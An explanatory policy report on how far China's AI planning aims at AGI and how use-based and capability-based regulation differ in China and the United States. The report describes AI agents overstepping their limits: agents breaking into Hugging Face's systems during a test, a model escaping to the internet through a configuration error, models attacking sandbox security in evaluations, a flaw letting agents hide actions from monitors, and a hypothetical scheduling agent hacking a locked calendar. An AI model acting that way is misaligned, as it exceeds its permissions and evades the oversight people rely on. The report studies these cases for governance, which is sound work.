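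The Chinese phrase has no preposition, so translators have to supply one. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates it as development paths "for" general artificial intelligence, while Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina, translates it as pathways "toward general-purpose AI". "Toward" implies that China has yet to reach general AI, whereas "for" could also describe an existing technology that needs direction.

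In the plan's next sentence, the drafters call for general large models and industry-specific models to develop in parallel, so they treat general models as something China already has. If *tongyong rengong zhineng* meant only such models, the drafters would have little need to call separately for exploring its development. The term probably refers here to something more advanced than today's chatbots, though not necessarily to human-level AI. Costigan prefers to translate it as "general-purpose", but she too takes the word "pathways" to imply a longer-term goal.

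She also describes this sentence as the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI. A box of research priorities in another chapter comes about as close. Its entry on AI covers chips, model architectures, algorithms and safety, but not general AI. However, its entry on brain science calls for building "brain-inspired general intelligent systems" (类脑通用智能系统). "Build" is a firmer verb than "explore". The phrase's appearance under brain science suggests that at least some of the plan's drafters associate general intelligence more with neuroscience than with language models.

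Analysts disagree about whether the March 2026 reference is a first. Trivium China calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and its earlier note, *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), calls the plan the first "consequential" national document to mention AGI. AI Safety in China describes it as the first such mention since 2023. The State Council used the same characters in 2017 and the Politburo used them in 2023, but the 2017 phrase named a research topic and the 2023 readout was a press summary of a meeting. This appears to be the first time a national plan has made developing general AI a task in its own right, which carries some weight in a five-year plan. However, Costigan notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention AGI.

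The Chinese text of the AI Plus Opinions does not use the term (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) either, though it contains many references to models and agents. In the two nearest passages, the State Council supports exploring several technical routes and new model architectures, and encourages young researchers to venture into AI's "no-man's-land". This wording leaves room for work on AGI, but the State Council does not ask for it.

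### The case that AGI is central

The Jamestown Foundation article makes the fullest case that commentators have underestimated Beijing's interest in AGI. It describes AGI as a top priority for the Party, whose AI strategy has two "inseparable" parts: breakthroughs in general models and wide deployment. According to the article, deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs give China capabilities that no foreign government can withhold and might eventually lead to AGI. The article argues that each part supports the other, so asking whether Beijing prefers applications or AGI misunderstands the strategy.

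The article's best evidence comes from city governments. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In May 2023, less than four weeks after the Politburo's remark, the city issued measures to promote "general artificial intelligence". These included funding for large-model algorithms and research into new routes to general AI through embodied and brain-inspired systems. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that divided the subject into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

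Beijing's measures included, according to Heide, a plan for Alibaba's cloud business and a city supercomputing centre to pool and subsidise computing power, apparently with priority for large-model teams based in the city. Officials called the need for computing power "urgent" and intended to draw on Tianjin and Hebei as well. They also planned a data partnership with nine initial members, and showed interest in "intent alignment", the problem of getting a model to do what people want. Heide saw these measures as a clear shift towards the approach of OpenAI and DeepMind.

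Chinese public bodies spend money on something they call general AI, but it is less certain that they mean AGI. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a general AI "innovation application" competition that drew more than 120 companies. Anhui province co-hosted a similar contest with over 300 teams, and some winners could receive subsidies worth millions of dollars if they brought their projects to the province. A company can only enter an application contest with technology that already exists, so the organisers of these contests must have meant general-purpose AI. Local officials also had an obvious reason to borrow a phrase that the Politburo had just endorsed.

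The article's argument about national policy is weaker. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its officials to plan for general large models alongside industry-specific ones, and the article concludes from this that AGI had become part of the "operating system" of industrial strategy. But a general large model is a product like Alibaba's Qwen, and a steelworks can use one to summarise its maintenance records without working towards AGI.

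The article makes the same jump with agents. It describes the AI Plus targets as "AGI-linked", although an agent that only books train tickets would presumably count towards the 90 percent adoption rate. It also paraphrases the State Council as wanting "AI-native enterprises" whose operating logic is rooted in "general intelligence", but the Opinions say this logic is based on artificial intelligence (基于人工智能), without the word "general".

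Xi's own speeches require still more interpretation. The Jamestown Foundation article concedes that he did not use the term at the 2018 study session but argues that his call for frontier breakthroughs "presupposed AGI ambitions". It also reads AGI into the official phrase "new-generation AI", on the grounds that the 2017 plan of that name included generalisable intelligence. That plan also covers virtual reality and quantum computing, so Xi's use of the phrase does not by itself show that he means AGI. The plan does call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", but in machine learning this usually means that a system can handle cases it did not see in training, as a good spam filter does.

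Finally, the article cites the head of Alibaba as a sign that the "Party-state" regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary. He has called AGI a certainty, but he was speaking for a private company.

Most of these objections do not refute the idea of two pillars. AI Plus backs frontier research as well as applications, so it is wrong to describe China's strategy as only applications. But the article does not establish that the frontier research is aimed at AGI. Beijing has other reasons to want the best models, such as scientific research, cyber defence and independence from American suppliers, and all of them would apply even if its leaders thought AGI was impossible.

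### Song-Chun Zhu's version of AGI

BIGAI is the clearest case of state support for AGI by that name. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯), is a computer vision specialist who took his doctorate at Harvard and taught for years in the United States, most recently at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to a BIGAI brochure, he returned to China in September 2020 to set up the institute. In 2021 he started classes in general AI at Peking University and Tsinghua University. Two years later BIGAI and Peking University jointly established a national key laboratory for general AI, and the education ministry backed a programme to train researchers in the field. The central government, and not only the city of Beijing, has therefore endorsed research on general AI.

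Zhu's team presented its main result, a digital little girl called Tong Tong, in 2024. The brochure calls her the world's first general intelligent agent, and Beijing's government mentioned her in its work report that year. In an interview with the state broadcaster CGTN, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu said her world began as a table with some toys, which she learned to pick up, move and pile into shapes. The team then gave her a room, where she could walk, dance and turn somersaults, and later a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine. Parents, grandparents and a younger brother joined her there. She went on to a kindergarten and now lives in a simulated town, where one of her tasks was to ask around to find out who was responsible for a cat.

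For Zhu, AGI is an agent that develops step by step as its world gets larger and its tasks more abstract. He said that most leaders of companies that talk about AGI have not researched it deeply and use the term "for fundraising, to attract public attention". He also rejected the media's contrast between an America that pursues AGI and a China that sticks to AI Plus.

Zhu is not a neutral judge, since he competes with those companies for money and talent. But his work shows why it is risky to infer from an institute's name that China is in a race to AGI. OpenAI and its rivals have relied mostly on training ever larger models on huge amounts of data. Zhu's agent, Tong Tong, learns household chores in a simulated apartment, which is a different approach and probably a much slower one. A Chinese official could cite Tong Tong as real progress on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but an American laboratory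 would not recognise it as progress towards AGI at all.

Chinese researchers and companies do not share a single definition of AGI either. Geopolitechs notes that public remarks about AGI often express one person's view, because many companies have no agreed definition internally. Officials say little about it, so foreign experts tend to guess. One guess is that China is hiding something like the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

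### The case that AGI is marginal

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They report that most of China's influential policy advisers think current methods are a promising step towards AGI but probably not sufficient to reach it. They add that it is unclear whether top leaders even consider AGI desirable. Beijing has set no national target for AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a large investment like the Manhattan Project.

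Their essay predates the five-year plan, but most readers of the plan have reached similar conclusions. AI Safety in China calls the plan's wording on AGI "deliberately cautious", with no date and no commitment to any one technical route. It also finds that the previous five-year plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, whereas the new one focuses on productive use. If AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy by 2025, one would expect the opposite change. *China's Next Technology Push*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation, similarly concludes that Beijing puts broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation.

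Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had produced seven of the world's 28 most capable language models. Yet Martin Chorzempa, in DigiChina, counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. Perhaps the best explanation is that AI has become far more prominent in Chinese planning, but mostly as a technology to use.

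The plan's verbs support the cautious reading. It calls for China to "develop" a fault-tolerant quantum computer, which is also an unsolved problem, but only to "explore" general AI. The plan uses "explore" for things China is not ready to commit to, such as spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren.

The absence of a target for AGI is weak evidence that Beijing doesn't want it, because the plan's table of headline indicators has no target for AI adoption either, and Beijing clearly wants adoption. AGI would also be much harder to measure than grain output.

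Beijing's support for several technical routes is also ambiguous. It shows that Beijing has not relied entirely on scaling, the practice of improving language models by giving them more data and computing power. But a government that badly wanted AGI and doubted that scaling would produce it would also fund robots, brain-inspired systems and new architectures. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe the advisers as sceptical about how soon AGI will come and by what method, which is compatible with wanting it very much. That scepticism may also have weakened since 2025, as models have improved.

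### Hedging

A third possibility is that Beijing has not decided whether to pursue AGI. Trivium China describes the word "exploring" as a hedge, because officials do not seem convinced that current scaling methods are the only route to more general AI and may be reluctant to tie national strategy to a concept that experts still dispute. Costigan similarly interprets the plan to mean that Beijing considers AGI worth researching "without staking the future" on its arrival, and lets companies pursue it as long as it does not become the country's only approach to AI.

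This would be a reasonable policy for a government that thought AGI was possible but uncertain. Suppose officials put the chance of AGI within ten years at one in five. Redirecting most of the country's AI spending to it would probably waste the money, but they would not want to ignore it either. They might fund an institute like BIGAI, support a few rival approaches, train specialists, and build data centres that would be useful whether or not AGI arrived. They could then move quickly if the odds rose.

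Hedging explains the mixed evidence better than the other two readings. It accounts for both the national key laboratory and the plan's single cautious sentence, and for the support for new architectures in a programme mostly about applications. It also fits the observation in American Affairs that the central government has not settled on one school of thought about AI.

Hedging would also explain many other patterns of evidence, since almost any combination of research and applications looks like a hedge after the fact. The word also suggests a deliberate strategy, and there may not be one. Many ministries and advisers contribute to a five-year plan, and a phrase about general AI could have got in because one group wanted it and nobody else objected. The resulting document can look like careful hedging even if no official ever considered the odds of AGI.

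### What would settle it

How the state uses money and chips, and what targets it sets for officials, are better evidence of whether it wants AGI than more mentions of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Further mentions will not settle the question because each would raise the same translation problem, whereas spending, chip use and targets should differ depending on which of the three readings is correct.

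| Evidence | If AGI is a central goal | If AGI is marginal | If Beijing is hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Very large sums for a few frontier projects | Money for applications, with AGI research funded as ordinary science | Steady support for several routes to AGI, but far less than for applications |
| Computing power | The best chips reserved for training frontier models | Chips spread among many users | Mostly spread out, with some reserved for research and plans for larger clusters |
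| Officials' targets | Goals for what models can do | Goals for adoption and industry size | Adoption goals for most officials, research goals for a few institutions |

It is currently hard to tell from public budgets whether the Chinese state prioritizes AGI, because Stanford University's estimate of state-led investment in AI companies does not separate money for training frontier models from money for face recognition or factory software. Knowing BIGAI's annual budget would help, because it could be compared with the cost of the pilot bases under AI Plus. If the institute received less than a single base for testing medical software, it would be hard to argue that AGI was a top priority.

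There is more evidence on computing power. The city of Beijing's 2023 measures favoured large-model teams, but they applied only there. The national five-year plan aims to pool computing power across the country and send work to data centres with spare capacity, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in DigiChina. It also encourages companies to move to public clouds, because only about 28 percent of the Chinese market uses cloud services, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. These national measures would mainly help ordinary users, since idle machines scattered among many small data centres are a poor substitute for one large cluster when training a frontier model.

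The official position on very large clusters seems to have become more tentative. In August 2025 the State Council wanted to speed up their construction, but the five-year plan of March 2026 called only for assessing whether to build them (论证). This does not necessarily show indifference, because the plan uses the same verb for an international research station on the Moon, a project China has pursued for years. A decision to build such a cluster for the exclusive use of one or two laboratories would be strong evidence for the view that AGI is central, particularly if it left cloud customers without chips.

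China's public plans are not enough to rule out a secret state project to build AGI. But such a project would need a large share of the country's scarce advanced chips and many of its best researchers, and the companies that now employ those researchers would probably notice them leaving.

The goals that Beijing passes down to local officials are the clearest indication so far of whether the state wants AGI. Chongqing, a south-western municipality of more than 30 million people, published an AI Plus action plan in December 2025. It aims for an adoption rate above 70 percent by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and above 80 percent by 2027. In July 2026, the Chongqing Municipal People's Government published a longer-term plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). Its numerical goals for 2030 are an adoption rate above 90 percent and a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion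 yuan. The plan also promises major breakthroughs in key technologies but sets no numerical target for them.

An ambitious official in Chongqing therefore has good reason to put AI into phones, clinics and car factories, and little reason to care about AGI. But Chongqing is only one city, and it presents itself as a centre for applications. Beijing and Shanghai would be a fairer test because they have AGI programmes. If their leaders had to meet targets for the capabilities of local laboratories' models, the case that AGI is central would be much stronger.

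## What does each priority imply for governing risk?

Officials who want AI in every clinic and car factory will ask what could go wrong there. Officials who expect a company to build AGI also have reason to worry about what could go wrong in the company's laboratory. The first concern leads to use-based regulation, which applies rules according to how, where or to whom someone offers an AI system. The second leads to capability-based regulation, which applies rules according to what a model can do or how much computing power its developer used to train it, whether or not the model is on sale.

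### If AI is a tool to spread

A tool's dangers depend mostly on how it is used. The same language model might recommend a film to one person and a dose of insulin to another, where a mistake could kill. A regulator who examined only the model would miss this difference in risk, because the model's parameters are the same in both cases.

It therefore makes sense to regulate AI according to how it is used. Officials identify the settings in which errors would hurt people and assign each one to the agency that already understands it. A medical regulator checks diagnostic tools and a transport ministry checks self-driving cars, while other agencies oversee personal data, chatbot content and the effect on jobs. A company's duties usually begin when it offers a service, and if the service causes harm, the regulator can order the company to fix or withdraw it.

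A government that puts applying AI first will see slow adoption as harmful. Suppose a tool for reading scans would prevent 120 deaths a year in a province but cause 20 through its own mistakes, and another year of testing would halve the mistakes. Waiting would lose a net 100 lives in the first year and save 10 more in each later year, so it would take ten years to make up the loss. A regulator who reasons this way will often approve a product early and have it improved while in use.

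But the reasoning only works if the harm stays limited and somebody can correct it. If the tool also had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that killed a million people, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives, and a year of testing that removed the danger would be well worth it. Much of the disagreement between the two styles is about whether AI carries risks like this.

### If the goal is AGI

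A developer that aims at AGI wants a system that can do almost any intellectual task, which would include attacking computer networks and helping to design a pathogen. Regulators could not list all its uses. Such a system could also do harm before it had any customers. A thief could steal the model's weights (the main part of its parameters) and run a copy, the developer's own staff could misuse it, or the model could take unauthorised actions during training or testing.

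In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had not released the model involved, so a rule that applied only to public services would not have covered the test, though ordinary laws against hacking might have. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

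A capability-based regulator therefore starts with training. Computing power is a convenient trigger for regulation because developers know roughly how much they will use before they begin. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The regulator would then want tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for the model's weights, and conditions under which the developer must stop. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits in advance to specific precautions if its model crosses a given threshold. Committing in advance matters because a developer that has just spent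 heavily on a model will be tempted to decide that the test results are not worrying.

Capability-based rules can miss much everyday harm, since even a simple program far from the frontier can reject older job applicants. The rules also cover only the dangers that were foreseen and listed. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now deal with persuasion through its restrictions on how people use its models. Even a laboratory that relies on capability thresholds may therefore leave some dangers to rules about use.

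### Neither priority settles the style

A government can want AGI and still reject capability-based rules. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts from rival camps in the AI debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless people stop it, calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate its development. The investor Marc Andreessen also expects technology to transform the world, but he regards regulators as obstacles to progress. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text from each camp, so their comparison shows that both positions exist but not how common they are.

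A government that cares only about applications may still need to know what the most capable models can do. Its hospitals, banks and power grids will depend on software, and connecting more of them to AI increases the damage that a model able to break into software could do. Wider use of AI therefore strengthens the case for rules based on models' capabilities, even if nobody in the government believes in AGI.

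Regulators can also combine the two styles. Zhang and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models judged to pose systemic risks because of their size and capability, and another for high-risk uses. Use-based regulation can also apply before release. China requires some providers to assess their models before offering them to the public, although the checks mainly concern content and security.

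A regulator's beliefs about harm probably matter more than the government's goal. Capability-based rules appeal to people who think a model could cause severe and irreversible harm before anyone puts it to use, whether or not they want AGI. Use-based rules are easier to start with, whatever the government's goal, because most countries already have a health ministry that can write rules for medical AI, but few have an agency that knows how to inspect a training run.

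### From the laboratory to the hospital

A hypothetical case shows how the styles differ in practice. A start-up trains an open-weight model for programmers that turns out to be very good at finding software flaws. Another company later builds the model into an agent that schedules a hospital's appointments. One country has only use-based rules, and another has only capability-based rules.

The start-up trains its model with 2 × 10^26 operations, double the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. In the capability-based country, exceeding the threshold is enough for the regulator to step in and ask how the start-up will test for dangerous capabilities and whether it has protected the weights from theft. In the use-based country, the start-up hasn't offered a service yet, so only data protection officials have a reason to intervene, and only if it trained the model on private records. A more efficient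 developer that produced an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the threshold and escape the capability-based regulator too.

**Testing.** The start-up's testers give the model a copy of a well-defended web browser. The model finds a flaw unknown to the browser's makers (a "zero-day") and writes a program that uses it to take control of another computer. OpenAI counts working remote zero-day attacks against well-defended systems as a sign of "High" cyber capability. A capability-based regulator with a similar threshold would forbid release until the start-up had adequate safeguards, while the use-based regulator would still have nothing to inspect. But tests reveal only what testers manage to draw out of a model. If the testers had given this one ten minutes and no programming tools, they might have concluded that it was harmless.

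If the start-up kept the model on its own servers, it could monitor requests, reserve the hacking skills for trusted security teams and withdraw the model after an incident. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the model from people who have downloaded it, and they can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The capability-based regulator therefore has to act before publication, perhaps by making the start-up wait until software companies have fixed the flaws the model found. In the use-based country, much depends on how the law defines a service, and uploading a file for programmers may not count as one. If the start-up also offers a public chatbot, officials will check whether its answers are lawful and accurate, but they may never test whether it can break into a browser.

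The use-based regulator has the most to do at the hospital, because the agent there works in healthcare and reads patients' records. Inspectors can test whether it puts urgent cases first, is fair to patients who speak little of the local language, keeps records private and lets a nurse overrule it. In the capability-based country, nobody makes these checks because the hospital has not trained a frontier model. A patient there could miss an operation because of an ordinary scheduling error.

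Even a country with both sets of rules could overlook one danger. Suppose a patient urgently needs an operation, but the operating theatre's calendar is locked. The agent finds a flaw in the calendar software and unlocks it. The health inspectors had tested how well the agent makes appointments but had no reason to test whether it could hack. The start-up's testers knew it could, but they never saw it work in a hospital. To prevent this, the hospital would have to get the start-up's test results, and someone there would have to understand what they meant for a scheduling agent.

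Some evidence suggests that models can behave like this. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gave two of its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards and had told the models to develop attacks, so a scheduling agent would probably do this much less often.

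The start-up's model could also help the hospital by finding flaws in its record system before criminals do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, tells officials to give organisations such as rural hospitals more access to cybersecurity tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate. Keeping the start-up's model from the public might protect hospitals from attackers but could also leave them without a useful defence.

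### American laboratories and their thresholds

The leading American laboratories fit the capability-based style fairly well, at least in the rules they set for themselves. OpenAI, whose stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The framework now defines two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with Critical capability could open up entirely new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release.

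On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and added protection for the model's weights. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical designation, its first for any model.

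A model qualifies as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its decision partly on tests by experts. In one test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another, it gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

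OpenAI also paused some of its training. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

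A use-based regulator would have had little reason to order these pauses, because most of the danger arose before release. The precautions were also expensive; OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A hospital using Astra to schedule appointments could in principle have its agent stopped halfway through the day.

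Other laboratories have restricted access too. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted partners, including big technology companies and banks, though Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had added another 150 organisations.

The main weakness of these arrangements is that each company judges itself. At OpenAI, a group of senior safety staff recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders make the final decision and can also change the rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework just as its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. There were good reasons to revise the framework, which largely dated from 2023, and the company wanted it to cover more of the training process. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision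 improves a threshold or just makes it more convenient for the company.

Outside reviewers have found problems that OpenAI's own rules did not prevent. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

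### Federal policy

The federal government fits the capability-based style less well, partly because it has more than one aim, and much of its policy resembles China's. The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), the AI Action Plan, treats AI as a contest and calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" American leadership in technology a matter of national security. But it also promotes adoption at home and lists healthcare among the sectors that have been slow to use AI. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes an accompanying order that sets up a programme to spread American AI technology around the world.

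In September 2026, President Trump told the federal government to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The term can therefore refer to an ordinary chatbot in official usage, so its adoption does not show that Washington has made AGI its goal.

Trump's executive order of June 2026 comes closest to federal capability-based regulation. It directs the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly denies officials any authority to create a licensing requirement.

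The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, is also voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers. Companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and after release, and to set up an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works. They also agree to have an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies choose their own auditors and have no common testing method. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presents it as proof that the companies are taking responsibility.

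The White House seems to worry at least as much about how people use AI. In March 2026 it asked Congress for legislation to protect children, restrain electricity prices, respect intellectual property and prevent censorship, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). None of these goals requires an interest in AGI.

According to American Affairs, Washington has been reluctant to regulate algorithms, but its many rules on power lines and buildings slow the construction of data centres. The journal describes China as almost the reverse. This suggests that pursuing AGI does not reliably lead a country to regulate models by their capabilities, since the United States has the most ambitious laboratories but regulates buildings more strictly than models.

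The US federal government has one binding rule with a threshold for computing power, the November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, but it applies only to exports. An American laboratory can train a model at home on many thousands of advanced chips without federal permission.

### State laws and the next Congress

Some states have gone further than the federal government. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require large developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risk and follow it.

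| Measure | Whom or what it covers | Main requirement | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Government access for up to 30 days | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies that signed | Monitoring, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | No |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | A published safety policy, and reports within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
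| New York RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Large developers | A published safety policy, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 | Developers that train models above 10^26 operations | Reports of safety incidents, among other duties | Not yet law |

The state laws make part of the laboratories' voluntary practice mandatory. California, for example, requires developers to describe how they test for dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to evade the developer's control, and what they will do if a model crosses one of their thresholds. But Zhang and colleagues describe both laws as centred on transparency. Each developer still writes its own policy, so one with lax thresholds could comply more easily than one with strict thresholds.

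Congress may eventually replace or strengthen these laws. The original version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she also wants audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Such audits would be a clear example of capability-based regulation, since the danger would arise inside the laboratory.

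Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds that both parties are interested in safety rules for frontier models. Proposals range from incident reporting to Senator Bernie Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence. As of early December, however, the Associated Press reported no consensus on what a final law should contain, and Trump still objected to anything that might hold the industry back.

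The United States only partly fits the capability-based style. Its AI labs have detailed thresholds that they can revise, two of its largest states require such policies by law, and its federal government mostly invites companies to cooperate.

### The race argument

An AGI goal may be a reason to take more precautions, but it could also lead to fewer, because a laboratory that pauses may lose the race to one that doesn't. In a simple model of this problem, two laboratories each choose whether to spend six months on safety tests or skip them.

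Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. The chance of a disaster is 5 percent if the winner has tested its system and 15 percent if it has skipped the tests. If both laboratories test or both skip the tests, they are equally likely to win. If only one skips them, it wins four times out of five. Suppose for now that a disaster destroys the value of the prize but does no other damage to the laboratories. The table gives one laboratory's expected gain.

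| | Its rival tests | Its rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 47.5 | 19 |
| It skips the tests | 68 | 42.5 |

Each laboratory does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, so both skip them. Each then expects 42.5 instead of the 47.5 it would expect if both tested, and everyone else faces three times the risk of disaster. The numbers are invented, but many others would give the same result.

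A disaster would also harm the people who run the laboratories. If the harm to each laboratory would exceed about 256 on the same scale, testing becomes the better choice provided that the rival also tests. But if a laboratory expects its rival to skip the tests, the harm has to exceed 1,175 before testing is the better choice, because the rival will probably win and may cause the disaster anyway. Between those two figures, each laboratory's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so an inspector whom both trusted could be enough to make both test, even without a penalty for skipping.

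Some evidence suggests that competition weakens precautions. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the June order would have asked for 90 days of government access before release. Trump withdrew a draft in May, partly because of the longer review period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. Basu also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to dislike delays, so none of this proves that the race to AGI was the cause.

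OpenAI's pauses are evidence to the contrary. The company slowed its most advanced work twice in three months, although its rivals were free to continue. But the general pauses lasted only two weeks and 11 days respectively, and both followed embarrassing security failures. They show that a laboratory will accept a short delay after something has gone wrong, but not whether it would wait six months because of a test result while a competitor moved ahead.

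Delay is also a disadvantage in a race to spread AI. A Chinese mayor who must meet an adoption target by 2027 may object if a health inspector wants two more years of trials. The disadvantage is usually smaller than in a race to AGI, though, because a hospital that is slow to adopt a scheduling agent can still buy a better one later. People who believe the first AGI will bring a decisive advantage think second place may be worth very little, so almost any delay looks dangerous to them.

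American politicians often argue that delay is dangerous because China is a rival in AI. If Beijing is hedging on AGI, as its plans suggest, Washington may have more time for safety tests than this argument implies. But American companies would still be racing each other. Because Chinese companies are short of chips, a laboratory such as OpenAI probably has more reason to fear that Anthropic or Google will reach AGI first than that a Chinese company will.

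## What do China's binding AI rules require?

In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2026, President Trump said that "China has no guardrails, by the way" (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he did not "mind guardrails" but opposed any that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022, and a company usually has to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. No American federal law requires such an assessment. The claim that China has no AI restrictions is therefore false if taken literally, though it is closer to the truth to say that China has none like those now before Congress. The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers based on the computing power they used in training, and China's main AI rules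 contain no such threshold.

### The main instruments

China has no single AI law. According to AI Safety in China in March 2026, legislators were likely to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws. However, the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Most of the detail is in ministerial rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, usually jointly with other ministries.

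| Instrument and date in force | Who is bound, and when | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions, March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate content, or to assign work | Explain the algorithm in outline, let users turn off personalisation, register influential algorithms | A warning, then a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases |
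| Deep synthesis provisions, January 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, images, voices or video, and their technical suppliers | Check users' identities, label realistic fakes, tell users to get consent before altering someone's face or voice | Set by other laws |
| Interim Measures for generative AI, August 2023 | Services that offer generated content to the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data, prevent banned output, handle complaints, pass an assessment if influential | Set by other laws; otherwise a warning, then suspension in serious cases |
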